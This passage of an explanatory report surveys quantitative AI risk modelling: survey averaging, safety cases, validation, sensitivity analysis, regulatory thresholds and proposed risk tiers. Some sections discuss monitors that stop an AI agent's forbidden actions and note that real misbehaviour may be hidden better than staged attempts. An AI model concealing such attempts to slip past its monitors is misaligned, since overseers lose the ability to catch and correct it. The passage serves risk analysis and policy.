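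The economist presented 1.6 per cent as the headline result, and critics replied that the ordinary average was the right summary. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 49 per cent. Among 200 such worlds, the 100 with the low risk would have one catastrophe in total, and the 100 with the high risk would have 49. That makes 50 catastrophes in 200 worlds, or 25 per cent, which is the ordinary average. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9 per cent, and anyone who bet on that basis would lose money.

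The survey's own results also rule out 1.6 per cent as the overall probability. A 7.6 per cent chance that the risk exceeds 35 per cent implies an overall probability of at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7 per cent.

The economist had borrowed the method from a study of why humanity has found no alien civilisations. If there were an even chance of ten billion civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but finding none would be no surprise. The average is misleading there because it doesn't show how likely it is that there are none. For AI, the aim is to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which the ordinary average does give.

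Uncertainty about the steps does not lower that average. For two independent quantities x and y:

average of (x × y) = (average of x) × (average of y)

In the interactive program, widening the ranges around Carlsmith's six figures lowered the median total from 5 to about 0.75 per cent but barely changed the average. If the program had instead listed six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, the same widening would have lowered the median chance of survival, making the world seem more dangerous only because a different outcome was split into steps.

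The geometric mean is better used to combine different people's forecasts of the same event. The geometric mean of the respondents' own totals is about 2.3 per cent, which is a reasonable summary of opinion for someone who wants to limit the influence of very high forecasts. But each of the 5,000 products mixes answers from several respondents, so it isn't any one person's forecast. SaferAI's simulations avoid this mixing because each draw takes all its values from one expert.

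The economist cared more about the spread than the headline figure, since a low-risk world and a high-risk one call for different policies. A buyer who knows that a house's wiring is either sound or very dangerous should pay for an inspection instead of planning for the average. This advice is useful if research can reveal which world we live in. The survey can't show that it will, because people may disagree about a risk even when no fact that would settle the disagreement can be discovered in time.

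### What risk modellers do instead

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* presents the six-step method as applicable to loss of control, but SaferAI has tested it most extensively on cyberattacks. In a later online discussion, SaferAI said it was taking a very different, more qualitative approach to loss of control.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies one such approach from safety engineering, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to AI. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a chain of component failures. The analyst maps who or what controls each part of a system and what feedback that controller receives, then asks how each command could cause harm if it were missing, wrong, late or cut short. For an AI agent, the analyst might find that an operator's order to stop would come too late because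 activity reports arrive only once an hour. The company can fix this without knowing how likely the agent is to misbehave, but the analysis does not show whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Developers also write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. Some researchers have tried to attach probabilities to the claims in these cases. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every supporting claim. If a case needs ten independent claims and each is 99 per cent certain, the conclusion is only about 90 per cent certain. For the conclusion to be 99.9 per cent certain, each claim would have to be about 99.99 per cent certain, which is hard to justify for a claim about an AI system's tendencies. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report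 grades such claims in words, and the AIRO forecasts of AI-caused catastrophe give numbers only for the overall outcome.

### Differences that analysts can still estimate

An analyst can compare the same AI system with and without a safeguard, even though there is no comparable world without AI. Suppose the company in the first example installs a monitor that stops nine of every ten attempts that would otherwise succeed. The expected number of successes falls from 2 a year to 0.2. If the agent makes 100 times as many attempts as assumed, the number falls from 200 to 20. The monitor cuts the risk by a factor of ten either way, so the company can choose between two monitors without knowing how often the agent misbehaves. But it needs to know the expected number of successes to decide whether to use the agent at all.

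Testers can also measure the monitor's success rate without waiting for real misbehaviour, by having people or AI systems deliberately attempt forbidden actions. This may overestimate the success rate if real attempts are better hidden. A monitor that stops nine in ten staged attempts but only half of real ones reduces the risk by a factor of two, not ten. Adding a second monitor that also stops nine in ten attempts would reduce the risk another tenfold only if its failures were independent of the first one's. Two monitors built on the same AI model may well miss the same attempts.

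The comparison works less well for Carlsmith's argument. If a safeguard halved the probability of the fifth premise (that the damage grows into a permanent loss of power), it would remove about 2.6 percentage points of risk on Carlsmith's figures, 35 on Soares's and 0.1 on the superforecasters'. All of them could accept that the total risk had halved, but only if they first agreed on how much the safeguard reduced the probability of that step. Soares, who put it at 95 per cent, would probably expect most safeguards to reduce it by much less than half.

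## Whether the estimates can be checked and used for decisions

Nobody can use past cases to check an estimate of loss of control, or of any other catastrophe that has not yet happened. Researchers can still test some of the numbers in a risk model, but regulators and companies have to make decisions about AI systems whether or not anyone has confirmed the overall estimate.

### Why rare catastrophes cannot validate a model

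An insurer can check a flood model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk modellers have no comparable records, because the catastrophes they model have not occurred and few near misses have been recorded.

Even a decade without an epidemic would do little to show whether an estimate of bioterrorism risk is right. Righetti's model puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.15 per cent without the AI system and 1.05 per cent with it. Suppose two analysts disagree about which figure describes the present world. A decade without an epidemic has a probability of 98.5 per cent on the lower figure and 90 per cent on the higher one, so it favours the lower figure by odds of only 1.09 to 1. It would take about 330 years without an epidemic for the odds to reach 20 to 1, and the AI systems in question would be obsolete long before then. A single epidemic would be stronger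 evidence, favouring the higher figure by seven to one, but people build these models to assess the risk before such harm occurs.

### Testing single steps and whole sequences

Jackson and colleagues recommend partial validation, which means checking one component of a model at a time. Researchers record the model's prediction for a step, run an uplift trial and compare the result with the prediction. They have to do this before they use the result to adjust the model, because the adjusted model will automatically agree with the trial.

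For example, a model might predict that 40 per cent of novices will succeed at a step with AI. If that is right and 50 novices try, between 13 and 27 will succeed in about 95 per cent of such trials. A result of eight would be strong evidence that the estimate is too high. Forecasters faced this kind of test when they predicted the results of the Active Site laboratory trial, and their median forecast for people with AI was about five times the actual success rate.

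Testing many steps can also show whether experts are overconfident. If they give 90 per cent ranges for 50 steps that researchers later measure, about 45 of the ranges should contain the measured value. If only 30 do, their ranges for steps that nobody can safely measure are probably too narrow as well.

Accurate estimates for single steps can still give a wrong total if the analyst combines them badly, so whole sequences need testing too. Anterola and colleagues report results from TLO, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview both completed 22 steps on average, but GPT-5.5 finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Chance could explain part of the gap, and an earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview found only 3 completions in 10 attempts. Still, an analyst who knew only the average number of steps would have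 expected the same success rate from both.

A simulation tests whether the AI system can link the steps together, which is the part of the calculation that tests of separate steps leave out. Success in a simulation doesn't establish how often real criminals would succeed.

### What records of real attacks can show

Records of real attacks are the most direct check on cyber risk models, but they are hard to interpret when AI, defences and reporting all change together. For example, if breach reports to a regulator rose from 200 to 1,600 a month after criminals started using a new AI system, the eightfold rise might be partly due to changes in defences or reporting.

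The number of reports depends on more than the attackers:

reports = attempts × share that succeed × share that victims discover and report

Many combinations of changes would produce the same eightfold rise. The multipliers below are invented.

| Explanation | Attempts | Success rate | Discovery and reporting | Actual breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More attacks, nothing else changes | × 8 | × 1 | × 1 | × 8 |
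| More attacks, better defences, more reporting | × 8 | × 0.5 | × 2 | × 4 |
| Slightly more attacks, much more reporting | × 2 | × 1 | × 4 | × 2 |

A predicted doubling of breaches would be right in the last case and far too low in the first. Reporting could rise because news of AI attacks makes companies check their systems, or because they use AI to search their own logs.

Details of the attacks would be more informative than the number of attacks. Evidence that nearly all were of familiar kinds would support SaferAI's decision to build its scenarios from known attacks. If investigators traced most of the rise in attacks to gangs that were already active, that would be evidence against the AI estimators' results, in which attempts per attacker are never the main source of increased harm.

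Even detailed records cannot confirm an estimate of uplift, because nobody can observe what would have happened in the same months without AI. Jackson and colleagues add that databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI played a part in an attack, even when other sources confirm that it did. As criminals build AI into their routine work, analysts will find it harder to identify attacks made without it. Controlled trials may then be the only way to estimate uplift.

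Dollar losses are no easier to use. Americans reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, while Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion for worldwide cybercrime costs, about 30 times as much. That estimate includes spending on defence, so it would rise if companies bought more protection, even with no increase in the money criminals took.

Researchers could get cleaner evidence by leaving the same decoy computers online each year, with the same weaknesses, and counting every attempt to break in. Better defences and more diligent victims would not affect that count, though skilled attackers might learn to avoid the decoys.

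### Sensitivity analysis

When data cannot settle an estimate, analysts can still find out which inputs matter most. In a sensitivity analysis, they change an input within its plausible range and see how much the result changes. In the invented example from earlier sections, criminals with AI make 180 attempts a year, the three steps succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and each success costs $2 million. Expected harm is $28.8 million a year, which is below the $50 million that a hypothetical regulator would accept.

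| Input | Plausible range | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 to 300 | $16 million to $48 million |
| Success at the middle step | 0.2 to 0.6 | $14 million to $43 million |
| Harm per success | $0.5 million to $10 million | $7 million to $144 million |

Harm per success is the only input that can raise expected harm above the limit by itself, so it is the best one to research first. But changing one input at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Expected harm would be $72 million with 300 attempts and a probability of 0.6 for the middle step, although neither change alone crosses the limit.

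Anterola and colleagues used a check of this kind to decide which of their conclusions to defend. They estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $68 billion a year to cybercrime, with a range of $14 billion to $136 billion depending on the baseline. That whole range is far above $1 billion, their reference figure for catastrophic harm. For access restricted to vetted customers, their central estimate is below $1 billion, but the top of the range is within a factor of two of that figure. They therefore make a firm claim only about public access.

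A stable result can still be wrong, because the analyst varies only what is already in the model. In the earlier example of a five-step attack, half the attackers are skilled and half are not. An analyst who treats the steps as independent, each with a probability of 0.5, gets about 3 per cent. Raising or lowering every step's probability by a tenth gives results between 1.8 and 5 per cent, which looks stable. The true figure is 29.5 per cent, and no change of that size would reveal it, because the model has no variable for the attackers' skill. Varying the inputs also cannot reveal a route that nobody listed, because its probability is zero in every run.

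Assumptions can also become false after the analysis is finished. Jackson and colleagues want modellers to keep a list of their assumptions, with the evidence for each, and to revise the model when an event undermines one. A new kind of attack or the release of a much more capable AI system would be a reason to revise it.

### What a risk threshold looks like in aviation

Regulators derived aviation's risk threshold, one catastrophic failure of each kind per billion flight hours, from accident records. Aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do at least as well. They assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the one per ten million hours equally among them to get one per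 billion hours for each.

Engineers calculate whether an aircraft meets this limit from the failure rates of its parts. They don't count crashes, because a fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 67 years to fly a billion hours. Aviation therefore also depends on a model, but engineers can test the parts thousands of times and expect them to behave the same way in service.

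A limit for AI would also need a unit to replace the flight hour. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show how much the choice matters, because a probability can look negligible for one interaction with an AI system and large for a year of use. For instance, if one conversation in a trillion led to a disaster and people held a billion a day, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be about 31 per cent.

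### What the European and Californian rules require

The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating it. Developers can voluntarily follow the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, and the code is more specific about procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, developers of the most advanced models commit to modelling each systemic risk (Measure 3.3) and estimating it (Measure 3.4). They must also set criteria for acceptable risk and use those criteria to decide whether to proceed.

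The code does not require numerical estimates. A developer may give a percentage and a sum of money, or may describe a risk as unlikely with a high impact. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* asks developers to describe and justify their own risk tiers. Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached, and may give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

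*California SB 53* (2025) sets numerical thresholds for harm but not for probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model contributes materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but with no probability threshold, one company could treat a 0.1 per cent chance as immaterial while another acted on it.

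Large developers in California set their own capability thresholds and publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the state will publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027. These reports may eventually help test risk models, but there should be few of them because most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. As Anterola and colleagues note, California's law penalises a company for breaking its own framework, not for exceeding a limit that applies to all companies.

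Developers therefore publish safety frameworks, test results and a judgement about whether each model has crossed a threshold. None of the cyber and biology thresholds that Anterola and colleagues quote from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind includes a probability or an amount of harm. Google DeepMind's come closest, since they refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but they do not specify how much harm is severe.

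Such differences in wording affect what companies do. In April 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for cyber risk and introduced extra safeguards. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on TLO that year, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold at the time, so the result triggered nothing under it.

### Proposed limits and risk tiers

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the paper by Anterola and colleagues, proposes minimum limits for all developers:

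| Danger | Proposed trigger for stronger safeguards |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model completes all of TLO at least some of the time, using at most 100 million tokens (fragments of text that it reads or writes) |
| Biological weapons | None yet, because no suitable test or set of expert estimates exists |
| Automated AI research | The model makes AI progress at least five times faster than its trend for at least three months |

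The cyber limit is easy to understand, and no model before 2026 would have crossed it. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result. With the type of interval they chose, however, a single success is always enough. For one success in ten attempts, for example, the lower end is 0.25 per cent. A capable model could also miss the limit through bad luck, since one that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would fail all ten attempts in 60 per cent of tests. Requiring two successes in, say, 100 attempts would reduce both problems.

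For biology, Anterola and colleagues describe the limit they would set if the evidence existed. A model would cross it when the 90th percentile of the simulated uplift ratios exceeded a level chosen in advance, such as 2. Only uplift in acquiring the agent, preparing it as a weapon and delivering it would count, because these are the stages that now hold attackers back. Under this rule, uncertainty could trigger safeguards even when the most likely uplift was well below 2. For example, the Active Site trial's pooled estimate for a typical laboratory task is a ratio of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which puts the 90th percentile at about 2.1. A model with similar estimates for the relevant stages would cross the limit. The rule would give developers a useful incentive to run larger trials, because narrowing the range could let them avoid the safeguards.

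Anterola and colleagues' limit for AI research is on the speed of AI progress rather than on harm. They consider it infeasible for now to model how faster progress would lead to harm. Their cyber limit doesn't depend on a harm estimate either, since they would keep it even if their dollar figures changed.

They use the harm estimate to calculate how effective safeguards would have to be. To cut added harm from $68 billion to $1 billion, restrictions would have to reduce attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5 per cent of what public access would allow. Across the range of baselines above, that target varies from 0.7 to 7 per cent. The $1 billion figure comes from SB 53, where it refers to a single incident. The $68 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes, so a model could add more than $1 billion of harm every year without causing a catastrophe as California defines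 it.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, proposes several levels of risk instead of a single limit. Each tier is based on an "X% chance of Y harm" and requires its own safeguards. In the memo's example, a 1 per cent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 per cent chance unacceptable, while for minor harm the figures might be 85 and 95 per cent. Because the tiers take account of both probability and severity, the risk of a rare disaster is not hidden in an average.

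Caputo and colleagues would add a safety buffer to allow for measurement error. If the limit is a 5 per cent chance and the true risk could be three times the estimate, the company would have to act once the estimate reached about 1.7 per cent. The buffer would be larger in the higher tiers and shrink as measurement improved. A company could choose the cheapest combination of safeguards that brings the risk down to an acceptable tier. Alternatively, a regulator could require particular safeguards in each tier. Caputo and colleagues think this may be better while nobody can reliably measure how much each safeguard helps.

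Where numbers would be too uncertain, they recommend defining tiers by scenarios. A partial version of a harm would place a system in a lower tier than the full version would. They would use capability thresholds only as a last resort. This reverses current practice, in which companies start with capabilities and rarely estimate harm.

### Why a few scenarios give only a lower bound

When a limit applies to total risk, it matters whether the model covers all of that risk. Most current models do not, and Jackson and colleagues add that there is no agreed standard for how many scenarios are enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

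A model that covers only some scenarios can show that an AI system is too dangerous, but not that it is safe enough. Suppose a regulator's limit is $100 million of added harm a year, and an analyst has modelled three scenarios that add up to $60 million. The system may still exceed the limit, because the scenarios left out could add more than $40 million. If the three scenarios had come to $120 million, the analyst could conclude that the system was over the limit without modelling anything else.

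This reasoning assumes that the three estimates are not too high. It also applies only to the harm that attackers cause. If the same AI system helps defenders, the net effect could be smaller than $60 million.

The partial model is more useful for comparing safeguards. If stricter identity checks would prevent $30 million of the modelled harm and a better filter would prevent $12 million, the identity checks are the better choice unless the filter prevents at least $18 million more than the checks do in the missing scenarios. An analyst can consider whether that is plausible without estimating every missing scenario. It may well be plausible if the filter works mainly against a kind of attack that the model omits.

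### The case against numerical estimates

Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that detailed models are worth building with current data. Extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy, because the result may depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. Participants also suggested combining several weak sources of evidence to get at least an order-of-magnitude estimate.

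Developers' incentives make the problem worse. Caputo and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be strongest for the most capable systems, which also carry the most risk. Gasiola and colleagues describe "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever definition of risk puts its system in a lower category. A company that assigns zero probability to harms it has never observed, for example, benefits from collecting less data. A regulator could reverse this incentive by requiring estimates to use the upper end of a confidence interval, which falls as a company collects more evidence of safety.

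In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, which is mainly about military uses of AI, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over a choice about acceptable deaths that belongs to elected governments and the public. They also accuse these groups of using safety engineering terms, such as "safety case", for claims that nobody can verify.

Khlaaf and West want AI systems in weapons and critical infrastructure to meet the numerical limits that already apply to other technology there. They follow Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate the risk and then leave society to decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people exposed, similar to the ordinary risks of daily life.

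Existing limits do not always transfer easily to AI, though. Starr's figure would allow one expected death a year among 10,000 neighbours of a power station, but 34,000 in a country of 340 million people who were all exposed to an AI system. Regulators therefore need a separate limit on what engineers call societal risk, the risk of events that kill many people at once.

The usual reply to sceptics is that a decision made without numbers still implies some. Suppose a safeguard would cost a company $10 million a year and prevent half of the harm its AI system adds. If the company counts harm to others in full and rejects the safeguard as too expensive, it is acting as if the added harm were less than $20 million a year, even if it never estimated that harm.

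This is a good reply to anyone who thinks words such as "significant" are safer than numbers. But the implied $20 million is not evidence about the true harm, and writing it down would not make it more accurate. The reply also does not answer Khlaaf and West's objection, since a company can publish every number and still decide for itself how many deaths are acceptable.

Separating the tasks would help with both problems. Some of the workshop's participants wanted developers to produce the first risk model and outside evaluators to challenge it with their own information. They also thought no organisation should sell services to a developer and later audit it. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers would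 also have no past AI catastrophes to work from, but they do not need approval to release a model.
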